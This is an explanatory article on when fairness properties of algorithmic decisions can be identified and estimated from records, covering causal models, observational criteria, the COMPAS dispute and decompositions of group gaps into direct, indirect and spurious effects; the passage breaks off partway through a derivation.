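# When fairness and other ethical properties of AI systems can be estimated from data

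## What does it mean to estimate a fairness property from data?

Algorithmic fairness is a field between computer science, statistics and law that studies decisions software makes or informs about people, such as whom to interview, lend to or release on parole. The main concern is that these decisions may wrongly depend on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that ought not to govern them. The field has grown quickly since the 2010s and produced many formal definitions of fair treatment. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) examines nineteen that are based only on causal relationships.

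An auditor checking whether a system meets one of these definitions often has little more than a file of past decisions. That is enough for some definitions, but others also require assumptions about how the decisions and the applicants' circumstances came about, however long the file is. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, distinguishes finding out whether a disparity exists from finding out why. Measures of association can show that a disparity exists but can't explain it, even with unlimited data. *Causal Humility* (2026) likewise treats a statistical disparity as evidence that still needs interpretation.

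### A hiring example

Suppose a firm uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. For each applicant, the firm's file lists their group (A, either 0 or 1), the region where they grew up (Z), whether they have a degree (W), and the model's decision (Ŷ, where 1 means an invitation). For some applicants, the file also lists whether they did the job well (Y), which is the true outcome the firm wanted the model to predict.

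The firm never learns Y for most of the people it rejects. Its file doesn't record family money, encouragement at school, or anything else that contributed to an applicant's degree, and the entries it does have may be wrong. The file also doesn't show what decision an applicant would have received if they had belonged to the other group. Better record-keeping could fill some of the other gaps but not this one, because each person has one group and receives one decision.

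### Defining, identifying and estimating

Before calculating anything, the auditor must define "fair". It could mean that the firm invites equal shares of both groups, that the model errs equally often for both, that group membership has no effect on invitations, or that a particular rejected applicant would have received the same decision as a member of the other group. These quantities differ, and a firm can do well on one and badly on another. The law does not settle on a single definition. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) builds on two legal doctrines: disparate treatment, which concerns whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared the same, and disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. Choosing a definition is a moral and legal decision that cannot be derived from data.

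The next step is identification, which means determining whether unlimited data of the kind the auditor has would settle the value of the chosen quantity. Plečko and Bareinboim formally define a quantity as identified, relative to a set of assumptions, if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of recorded data also give the same value for the quantity. Finding two such models that give different values is enough to show that the quantity is not identified.

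The hiring firm gives an example of such a pair. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 80% of group 0 but only 20% of group 1 grew up in the north. The auditor's copy of the file has only two columns, group and decision, and shows that the firm invited 52% of group 0 and 28% of group 1. Two very different practices could have produced these figures.

| | Region drives invitations | Group drives invitations |
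|---|---|---|
| Northern applicants invited | 60% of each group | 52% of group 0, 28% of group 1 |
| Southern applicants invited | 20% of each group | 52% of group 0, 28% of group 1 |
| Overall, group 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Overall, group 1 | 28% | 28% |
| Gap that group membership causes | none | 24 points |

Estimation, the last step, uses a finite sample to approximate the quantity. With 100 applicants in each group, a conventional 95% interval for the raw gap of 24 points runs from about 11 to 37. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 22.7 to 25.3. More applicants make the estimate of the raw gap much more precise, but they don't help distinguish between the two practices. A billion rows with the same two columns would still fit both, and the effect of group membership could still be zero or 24 points.

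If the file also lists each applicant's region, the auditor can compare applicants from the same region and tell the two practices apart. The auditor still has to assume that no other unrecorded factor is associated with both group and invitation.

Plečko and Bareinboim make a similar point with two models of university admissions, both of which yield a gap of 14 percentage points between men and women. In one, the university ignores gender, and women apply more often to departments that admit fewer people. In the other, the university considers gender and ignores department. A court that sees only the gap cannot tell which model describes the university, though in this case it could tell from a breakdown by department.

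The same problem arises outside fairness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it when testing whether a language model has the aims its developers intended: different hypotheses about the model can imply identical behavior under evaluation, and more observations from the same kind of evaluation do not distinguish between them.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

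To reason about what would happen under other conditions, the auditor needs some account of how the data arose. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that says how the variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors, which the literature writes as U. For the hiring firm:

- Z = f(U_Z): region depends on factors outside the model.
- A = f(U_A): so does group, and U_A and U_Z may be correlated, which is how one group comes to be concentrated in the north.
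- W = f(A, Z, U_W): whether someone has a degree may depend on group, on region and on unrecorded things such as family money.
- Y = f(A, Z, W, U_Y): so may later performance in the job.
- Ŷ = f(A, Z, W, U_Ŷ): the decision depends on the recorded variables and on any inputs that the file does not list, such as the wording of a cover letter.

The equation for Ŷ differs from the others because it is software that the firm could in principle inspect. Nobody wrote the equation for W, which represents schools, families and admissions offices, and an auditor will never have it in full.

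Researchers mostly can't determine the exact equations, so they usually make a weaker assumption in the form of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it may directly affect. Here arrows run from A and Z to W, and from A, Z and W to Ŷ. The arrow from A to Ŷ means that group might directly affect the decision, but it doesn't specify how much, or whether it does at all. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption, as Plečko and Bareinboim stress. Omitting the arrow from A to Ŷ would assume that group has no direct influence on the decision. Omitting a link between U_W and U_Ŷ assumes that no hidden factor, such as family money, affects both the degree and the decision.

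The graph also classifies the other variables by role. Region is a confounder because it accounts for part of the association between group and invitation without being an effect of group. Degree is a mediator because group membership may affect who gets a degree, and a degree affects who gets an invitation. An auditor who wants the whole effect of group should therefore hold region fixed and let degree vary. This classification is open to dispute. If housing discrimination pushed an applicant's family into the south, then region is partly an effect of group and belongs with the mediators, even though the data would be the same.

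### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(A=a), sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, do(A=1) replaces the equation for A with A=1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Region keeps its usual distribution, because group does not affect it, while degrees take the distribution they would have if everyone belonged to group 1. The resulting invitation rate is P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=1)). It generally differs from P(Ŷ=1 | A=1), the rate among people who actually belong to group 1, because those people are also disproportionately southern.

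If region is the only confounder, the auditor can compute the interventional rate from the file:

P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_z P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

The formula averages group a's invitation rates across regions, weighting each region by its share of all applicants. The raw rate averages the same regional rates but weights each region by its share of group a's applicants. Under the practice where region drives invitations, the formula gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for both groups, so the 24-point gap between the raw rates disappears.

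Confounding can also hide an effect. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalizes teachers whose pupils start the year at a low level. The raw firing rates are equal, at 5.8% for teachers of weak classes and of strong ones, so an auditor who checked only those rates would pass the system. But the location of the school influences both the level of the class and the firing decision. In rich neighborhoods the system fires a quarter of the teachers who have weak classes, but only a fifth of the classes there are weak, so these firings have little effect on the overall rate. Under an intervention that gave every teacher a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a strong class.

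A counterfactual concerns a particular person. For example, would an applicant who belongs to group 1, has no degree and was refused have been invited as a member of group 0? With a full structural model, we can answer this in three steps. We use the applicant's recorded data to narrow down the unobserved factors U, replace the equation for A with A=0, and solve the remaining equations with those same factors. Solving them may change whether the applicant has a degree. Editing the group field in the application and rerunning the software answers a narrower question, because the edited application still lists no degree, although the same person might have earned one as a member of group 0.

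### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in three layers, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches to seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers which things occur together, such as how often the firm invites members of group 1. Doing covers what follows an intervention, such as how often the firm would invite applicants if all of them belonged to group 1. Imagining covers what would have happened to someone, given what did happen.

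Answers at one layer do not in general determine answers at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this for the step from seeing to doing with an invented drug. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug appears to help because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom.

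A randomized experiment closes that gap, because assigning the treatment by chance breaks its link with everything else, but it does not reach the third layer. Suppose a researcher sends the firm applications with the stated group assigned at random, and the firm invites 40% whichever group is stated. One possibility is that the stated group never matters and the same applications succeed either way. Another is that 40% succeed only when they state group 0, a different 40% succeed only when they state group 1, and the remaining 20% never succeed. The experiment gives the same results in both cases. But the chance that a refused application stating group 1 would have succeeded under group 0 is zero in the first case and two in three in the second, and the results are compatible with any value in between. This chance is partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions confine it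 to a range rather than a single value.

Judea Pearl (2018) explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who have already had the treatment to see how they would have done without it. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out that different structural equations can predict the same result for every experiment but imply different outcomes for individuals. Claims about fairness to an individual, unlike claims about group averages, therefore rest on assumptions that no test can fully check.

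Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that if one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that the facts at one layer determine all the facts at the layer above. The theorem applies to whole layers and to an analyst who assumes almost nothing. A particular quantity can still be identified once someone adds a causal graph, as the effect of group was above once region was known to be the only confounder. So the practical argument in any audit is over whether the added assumptions are believable.

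### Positivity, and what a larger sample can repair

The formula for do(A=a) requires an invitation rate for each group in each region. If nobody from group 1 grew up in the north, that group's northern rate does not exist and the formula cannot be computed. Positivity rules this out by requiring every group to occur in the data at every relevant combination of the other variables. It can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, an auditor who wants to compare men and women with identical schooling cannot do so for graduates of a women's college, because there are no men among them.

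Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two failures that can look the same in a table. In their example, some people in a sample of 246 took a certain action. Fifteen people share one combination of background traits, and all fifteen took the action, so there is nobody with those traits to compare them with. If people with those traits cannot avoid the action, the comparison is not identified, and a larger sample only adds more people who took it. But perhaps 1% of such people do avoid it and the sample missed them by chance, which would happen 86% of the time with 15 such people and less than 1% of the time with 500. The analyst cannot tell from the table which situation holds and has to know something about the action itself.

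When one kind of case cannot occur, Zivich and colleagues suggest restricting the question to people for whom both kinds can, asking about a different policy, or accepting a range instead of a single estimate. When the cases are only rare, a larger sample helps up to a point, because variables such as exact age or income take so many values that some combinations stay empty at any realistic sample size. Analysts then fit a statistical model that fills the gaps from neighboring cases. This adds an assumption, which flexible machine learning does not remove. On this same small table, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) gave usable estimates when each final branch had to hold at least ten people. When the minimum was five, it could estimate the probability of avoiding the action as zero, and the analyst would then have to divide by zero.

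Maclaren and Nicholson (2019) show in *What can be estimated?* that even when a quantity is identified, its estimators can be unstable, so small changes in the data may change the estimate greatly. Whether this happens depends on the form of the equations, which a causal graph deliberately leaves unspecified. To learn a quantity from data, an auditor therefore needs it to be identified and also needs some reason to think that the relationships involved are well behaved.

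The data and assumptions an auditor needs vary greatly by property. Comparing error rates between groups requires decisions and true outcomes but little theory, provided the data are complete and accurate. Dividing a gap among its causes also requires a causal graph, and reaching a verdict on a single applicant requires assumptions about the equations behind that graph. Hidden common causes, missing outcomes for people the firm refused, and badly measured variables all limit what the data can establish, often leaving a range instead of a single number. Auditors who test language models directly, or who assess claims about harm, influence on opinion or human values, must also name the data and assumptions that would together determine the answer.

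## Which fairness measures can be computed from records alone, and what do they miss?

An auditor can check several definitions of fairness by counting how often each group receives a given decision and how often that decision turns out to be right. Researchers call these definitions observational criteria because they depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) study criteria that use just three variables: the group, the true outcome and the prediction. With two groups, two outcomes and a yes-or-no decision, an auditor can compute any such criterion from eight counts, one for each combination of values.

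### Four criteria and one table

Suppose the hiring firm once took on all 400 applicants for a trial period, regardless of the model's output, and recorded who did the job well.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did well, model's decision was to invite | 80 | 40 |
| Did well, model's decision was to reject | 20 | 10 |
| Did badly, model's decision was to invite | 20 | 30 |
| Did badly, model's decision was to reject | 80 | 120 |
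| Total | 200 | 200 |

Demographic parity requires equal invitation rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

The model invites 100 of the 200 applicants in group 0 (50%) and 70 of the 200 in group 1 (35%), so it misses demographic parity by 15 percentage points. An auditor can check this without knowing anyone's true outcome. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity doesn't restrict whom the firm invites within each group. The firm could reach parity here by inviting 30 rejected members of group 1 at random, and about 28 of them would have done badly. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model, since a model that invited exactly the people who would do well would invite 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1.

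Equalized odds compares people who had the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y), for y=1 and for y=0

The true positive rate is the share of good workers (y=1) whom the model invites. It is 80 out of 100 in group 0 and 40 out of 50 in group 1, or 80% in both. The false positive rate is the share of workers with y=0 whom the model invites. It is 20 out of 100 in group 0 and 30 out of 150 in group 1, or 20% in both. Both rates are equal across the groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. It suits cases where the main worry is that deserving people miss out.

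Calibration reverses the comparison and looks at people who received the same prediction:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=0) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=1), for ŷ=1 and for ŷ=0

In group 0, 80% of the applicants the model invites do well, and 20% of those it rejects would have done well. In group 1, the figures are 57% (40 of 70) and 8%. The model therefore fails calibration, even though it passes equalized odds.

Many models produce a score with several levels, and calibration has to hold at each level. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a related condition, predictive parity, which holds when people above a chosen cutoff have the same outcome rate in each group. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity because, among people above the cutoff, one group may have higher scores than the other. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan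 and Raghavan, 2016) requires more than calibration across groups. Under its stronger condition, 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 should have the outcome.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) lists eleven rates that can be computed from the four cells of one group's table of predictions and outcomes, and a fairness criterion can require any of them to match between groups. In spirit, these criteria all reduce to three conditions: the prediction is independent of group, the prediction is independent of group among people with the same outcome, or the outcome is independent of group among people with the same prediction.

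The choice among these measures has large practical consequences. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. With one cutoff for everyone, the lender earns 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not default are much less likely to qualify than other applicants who would not default. The lender earns 92.8% of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst.

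### What the counts depend on

These calculations require a recorded group, a valid outcome and a representative sample, but no causal graph. If supervisors at the firm underrate members of group 1, "did well" partly reflects the supervisors' bias, and the equal 80% rates describe agreement with their ratings rather than with actual performance.

The effect of missing records depends on the fairness measure. Suppose the file had lost a random half of the people who did badly. The false positive rate in group 1 would still be 20%, because the auditor computes it only among people who did badly. But the share of invited applicants in group 1 who did well would rise from 57% to 73%. Without the trial period, the firm would have outcomes only for people it invited. It could still compare the 80% with the 57%, but it could not calculate a true positive rate.

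Even a perfect sample gives imprecise estimates if it is small. The true positive rate in group 1 is based on the 50 people who did well, and a conventional 95% interval around 80% runs about 11 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50)). With 5,000 such people, it would run about 1.1 points either way. Precision depends on the number of people in the relevant cells, which can be small even in a long file, especially once an auditor divides groups further by age or sex. A comparison between groups is less certain still, because both rates are uncertain. The two rates of 80% in the table match exactly, yet the data are compatible with a true gap of about 14 points in either direction. A firm that reports "no significant difference" from a sample like this has therefore given very little evidence that the true rates are equal.

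### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The published counts give these rates:

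| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those scored low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the tool errs against Black defendants and in favor of white ones. Sampling error cannot explain the 21-point gap in false positive rates, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. The choice of cutoff does not explain it either. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

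The developer, Northpointe, rejected the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the reporters' statistics ignore the two groups' different rates of reoffending and that the scores are equally accurate for both. According to Chouldechova, the company relied on predictive parity, the fifth row of the table, while a separate reply by Flores and two co-authors tested calibration. Chouldechova's own analysis found that COMPAS is approximately calibrated and satisfies predictive parity at the disputed cutoffs. The difference between 63% and 59% is about as large as its margin of error.

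The sixth row looks less favorable to the company, with a gap of 6 points and a margin of about 3. Such a gap can appear even if defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. This is because the "low risk" category combines scores from 1 to 4, and white defendants' scores cluster at the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores spread evenly across it.

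Both sides relied on the same imperfect records. They used race as recorded by the sheriff's office. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% linked a score to the wrong criminal record. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the files on rearrest within two years, which many later studies reused. Rearrest is also a doubtful measure of reoffending, because an arrest is not the same as an offense. Chouldechova cites federal figures under which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, every row of the table that involves rearrest could be misleading.

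Chouldechova also checked whether other recorded facts explain the racial difference in false positives. Among defendants with no rearrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. This association does not show whether race itself raised anyone's score. Such data can at best give a range for that causal effect.

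### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides could be right about the numbers because no imperfect score could have satisfied them both. Suppose a tool is used on 1,000 people from each group, with the rearrest rates in the Broward data. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

In the Black group, 510 people will be rearrested and the tool flags 306 of them. Those 306 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 204 of the 490 people who will not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 42%. In the white group, the tool flags 234 of the 390 people who will be rearrested and 156 of the 610 who will not, a false positive rate of 26%. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that will be rearrested, since nothing in the tool's design favors either group.

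Chouldechova gives the general relation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across groups and p is not, FPR cannot be equal unless the tool makes no false positives. A designer can choose which equality to give up, but equalizing the other two measures may make the third much worse for one group. To lower the FPR for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while holding PPV at 59%, COMPAS would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who go on to be rearrested, compared with 28% in the actual data.

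Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores that have not yet been turned into yes-or-no decisions. They combine calibration within groups with two balance conditions. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

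The reason fits in one equation. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average is also a mixture of the average score s₁ of people with the outcome and the average score s₀ of people without it, so

p = p·s₁ + (1−p)·s₀

Under the balance conditions, s₁ and s₀ are the same for both groups, so the equation must hold at two different values of p. The right-hand side is a straight line in p, and it can equal p at two points only if s₀=0 and s₁=1, which is perfect prediction. An imperfect score that is calibrated must therefore violate at least one balance condition. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 25%, and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, calibration requires people without the outcome to average 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

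Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold even approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to human judges who assign risk estimates.

There are good arguments for both calibration and equal error rates. If a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently, and calibration removes that reason. Error rates matter because scores affect what happens to people. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high score brings a longer sentence. If the difference were one year, then at Broward County's false positive rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would be sentenced to about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*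 (2018) argues instead that formal criteria often do more harm than good when designers impose them as rules, and that policymakers should weigh the consequences of each policy directly.

### Two scenarios with the same data

No fairness criterion computed from records alone, even one that everyone accepted, can distinguish two lenders whose records have exactly the same distribution. Hardt and colleagues construct such a pair, whose practices most people would judge differently.

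The first lender profiles applicants by group. Group membership A is associated with repayment Y and determines a feature X₁, such as the language a person speaks at home, which is connected to repayment only through group. A second feature X₂, such as a record of financial activity, reflects whether the person is likely to repay and is connected to group only through repayment. The arrows are A → X₁ and A → Y → X₂. The most accurate score uses both features, so two people with the same financial record receive different scores if they belong to different groups.

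The second lender uses income, X₃. Group affects income and income affects repayment, so the arrows are A → X₃ → Y. The most accurate score is income itself, and the lender does not use group.

In the numerical version, A and Y take the values −1 and 1 (with Y=1 for repayment), and each group makes up half of the population. For the profiling lender:

- P(Y=y | A=a) = 1/(1+exp(−2ay)), so 88% of group 1 repay and 12% of group −1.
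- X₁ = A, and X₂ is Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The most accurate score is R* = A + X₂.

For the income lender:

- X₃ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centered at a+1 with probability 1/(1+exp(−2a)) and at a−1 otherwise.
- P(Y=y | X₃=x) = 1/(1+exp(−2yx)).
- The most accurate score is R* = X₃.

We can show that the records match by first comparing the scores in group 1. At the profiling lender, the 88% who repay have X₂ values centered at 1, and the lender adds 1 for their group, so their scores are centered at 2. The 12% who default have X₂ values centered at −1, so their scores are centered at 0. At the income lender, incomes in group 1 follow the same mixture by construction, with 88% centered at 2 and 12% centered at 0. The same reasoning applies to group −1, with centers at 0 and −2.

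People with the same group and score are also equally likely to repay at both lenders. At the income lender, a person with score r repays with probability 1/(1+exp(−2r)), whatever their group. At the profiling lender, the odds of repayment start at exp(2a) for a member of group a, and the evidence in X₂ multiplies them by exp(2X₂). The resulting odds are exp(2(a+X₂)) = exp(2r), which give the same probability as at the income lender. Group, score and repayment therefore have the same joint distribution at both lenders.

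An applicant from group −1 with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying. At the profiling lender, this applicant has a financial record of 1.5, and someone from group 1 with the same record would score 2.5. At the income lender, the applicant has an income of 0.5 on the model's scale. An auditor who has only groups, scores and repayments cannot tell which lender the data came from.

Every criterion that depends only on these variables must have the same result for both lenders. For each lender, the score R* is calibrated but violates equalized odds, since people who repay have an average score of 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R* − A, but adopting it would change the two lenders' practices in opposite ways. The profiling lender would stop considering group and go back to using X₂ alone, while the income lender would start considering group,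 subtracting one point from the income of everyone in group 1 and adding one for everyone in group −1.

Adding more columns does not help by itself, because an analyst can define X₃ as A + X₂ at the first lender, or X₂ as X₃ − A at the second, and then the full set of features has the same distribution at both lenders too. The auditor needs to know what the columns mean and how they arose. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their own criterion as a way to find and measure potential concerns, and warn that neither satisfying nor violating it proves whether a system is fair.

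### Unresolved discrimination

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formally describe what separates the two lenders. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if, in the causal graph, a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

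Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the overall gap in favor of men slightly reversed once analysts adjusted for department. If department choice is a resolving variable, then the path from gender through department to admission is acceptable, and only a direct arrow from gender to admission would count against the university. The graph does not settle whether department choice is a resolving variable. Kilbertus later called treating it as one a strong normative statement, since some departments may have driven women away through a hostile environment. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) treats questions about paths as a separate class, sorting fairness notions into observational, interventional, counterfactual and graphical queries on a causal model.

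If we accept income as a resolving variable, the income lender's score exhibits no unresolved discrimination, because group affects it only through income, while the profiling lender's score does, because group enters it directly. Since the two have identical distributions, no observational criterion can distinguish them. This argument proves Theorem 1 in Kilbertus and colleagues, which states that no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. This holds even when we know the joint distribution of the protected attribute, true outcome and features, and have already decided which variables are resolving. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

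The theorem rests on one pair of models, so it rules out only a test that works for every distribution. The data might still be informative in many particular cases, and they would be under a well-known assumption.

### Faithfulness

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once we hold others fixed. In the income lender's graph, group affects repayment only through income, so group and repayment are independent among people with the same income. In the profiling lender's graph, group and X₂ are independent among people with the same repayment outcome. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. These two graphs are not Markov equivalent, so one might expect data to distinguish them.

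They fail to do so because the shared distribution contains both independences, and each graph fails to imply one of them. A distribution is faithful to a graph if it has no independences beyond those the graph implies, so this one is faithful to neither graph. At the profiling lender, group affects repayment directly, but it carries no information about repayment among people with the same score, only because the lender adds exactly A to X₂. If it added half of A, people with equal scores would repay at different rates in the two groups, and the difference would show up in the data.

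Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume faithfulness, reasoning that exact cancellations in nature would be a remarkable coincidence. With that assumption, the independences in the data determine the graph up to Markov equivalence. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data do reveal unresolved discrimination under certain established conditions. But they argue that faithfulness can plausibly be violated when one of the variables is a predictor, because people design predictors and may aim for cancellation.

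Suppose a person's name P influences a feature X, with X = 2P + noise, and a developer wants a score that the name does not affect. The developer can use X − 2P. The graph then has arrows from P to the score both directly and through X, but the two influences cancel, so the score is independent of P even though the graph does not imply this. A similar independence arises unintentionally when a score is accurate. Hardt and colleagues note that the best unconstrained score already includes all the information that group membership can provide about the outcome, so outcome and group are independent among people with the same score. The profiling lender adds exactly A because that maximizes accuracy.

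An auditor who assumes faithfulness can therefore reach the wrong answer. Given only group, repayment and score, the auditor would see that group adds no information about repayment once the score is known, and would infer that group affects repayment only through whatever the score measures. That is the income lender's graph, but the auditor would also infer it from the profiling lender's records, where it is wrong.

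## When can the causes of a gap between groups be identified?

The profiling lender and the income lender have identical records, so an auditor can tell them apart only by knowing how the records arose. A causal graph is the usual way to state such knowledge, but drawing every arrow is hard when a file has dozens of columns. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the standard fairness model, that only requires the auditor to sort the columns into the protected attribute (A), confounders (Z), mediators (W) and the outcome that differs between groups (Y). In this section, Y is a firm's hiring decision, not later performance in the job.

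The arrows between these roles are the same as in the earlier hiring example, but the auditor does not have to specify the arrows within a role. If the mediators are schooling, work history and a test score, for example, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the effects defined below are the same regardless of which mediators affect which.

### Which hidden causes the model allows

The model allows A and Z to have hidden common causes, such as a history of segregated housing that links group to region. Datasets rarely contain the information needed to explain such associations. For example, Plečko and Bareinboim find that race is associated with both age and sex in the COMPAS data, but the data do not include possible common causes.

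There can be no other hidden common causes between roles. In the structural equations, the unobserved factors U_W and U_Y must be independent of each other and of U_A and U_Z. For instance, nothing unrecorded can affect both degree and hiring, or both group and degree.

The condition on degree and hiring is easy to violate, and violating it can make effects appear where there are none. Suppose half of each group comes from wealthy families. A firm ignores both group and degree, but it hires 60% of wealthy applicants and 20% of the rest because wealthy applicants interview better. In group 0, half of the wealthy applicants and half of the others have a degree. In group 1, half of the wealthy applicants and none of the others have one.

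The firm hires 40% of each group. But all the graduates in group 1 are wealthy, so it hires 60% of them and only 40% of the graduates in group 0. If the file omits wealth, the method described below produces two effects that don't exist: the firm directly favoring group 1 by 6.7 percentage points, and group 1 losing the same amount by having fewer degrees. Assigning group at random would not correct these estimates, because wealth is already unrelated to group in this example.

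The auditor also needs positivity, which here means that every combination of region and degree found in group 0 also occurs in group 1.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let Y(a1, W(a0)) be the decision an applicant would receive as a member of group 1, but with the degree status they would have had as a member of group 0. Let Y(a1) be the decision they would receive if their degree status also changed to what it would have been in group 1. Three effects then account for the gap:

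- Direct effect: DE(a0→a1) = E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | A=a0] − E[Y(a0) | A=a0]
- Indirect effect: IE(a1→a0) = E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | A=a0] − E[Y(a1) | A=a0]
- Spurious effect: SE(a1→a0) = E[Y(a1) | A=a0] − E[Y(a1) | A=a1]

The direct effect comes from changing the group that the firm responds to without changing degrees, and the indirect effect comes from changing only degrees. The spurious effect compares two sets of people under the same intervention, so any difference must come from how they already differed, which in this model is by region. Zhang and Bareinboim introduced these effects in 2018, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

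The gap is the hiring rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, and it satisfies

E[Y | A=a1] − E[Y | A=a0] = DE(a0→a1) − IE(a1→a0) − SE(a1→a0)

Subtracting IE from DE cancels the term with Y(a1, W(a0)) and leaves E[Y(a1) | A=a0] − E[Y(a0) | A=a0]. Subtracting SE then cancels E[Y(a1) | A=a0] and leaves E[Y(a1) | A=a1] − E[Y(a0) | A=a0]. This is the gap between the recorded rates, because setting a person's group to the one they already belong to doesn't change their decision. IE and SE are subtracted because they measure changes from group 1 to group 0, while the gap is measured from group 0 to group 1.

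### Computing the effects from records

The decomposition is plain algebra and holds in any causal model. The assumptions matter when the auditor computes the two terms that nobody observed, E[Y(a1, W(a0)) | A=a0] and E[Y(a1) | A=a0]. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives a formula that covers both:

E[Y(a, W(a′)) | A=a″] = Σ_{z,w} E[Y | A=a, Z=z, W=w] · P(W=w | A=a′, Z=z) · P(Z=z | A=a″)

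Here a is the group the firm responds to, a′ is the group that shapes the degree, and a″ is the group whose members we are asking about. The formula follows in three steps.

1. Divide the members of group a″ by region. Their shares are P(Z=z | A=a″). Group does not affect region, so people keep their recorded region when we imagine them in another group.
2. Find how many people in each region would have degree status w as members of group a′. Their degree status would be f(a′, z, U_W). Since U_W is independent of U_A and U_Z, it has the same distribution among members of a″ and members of a′ from that region. The share is therefore P(W=w | A=a′, Z=z), which the auditor can read off from the actual members of a′.
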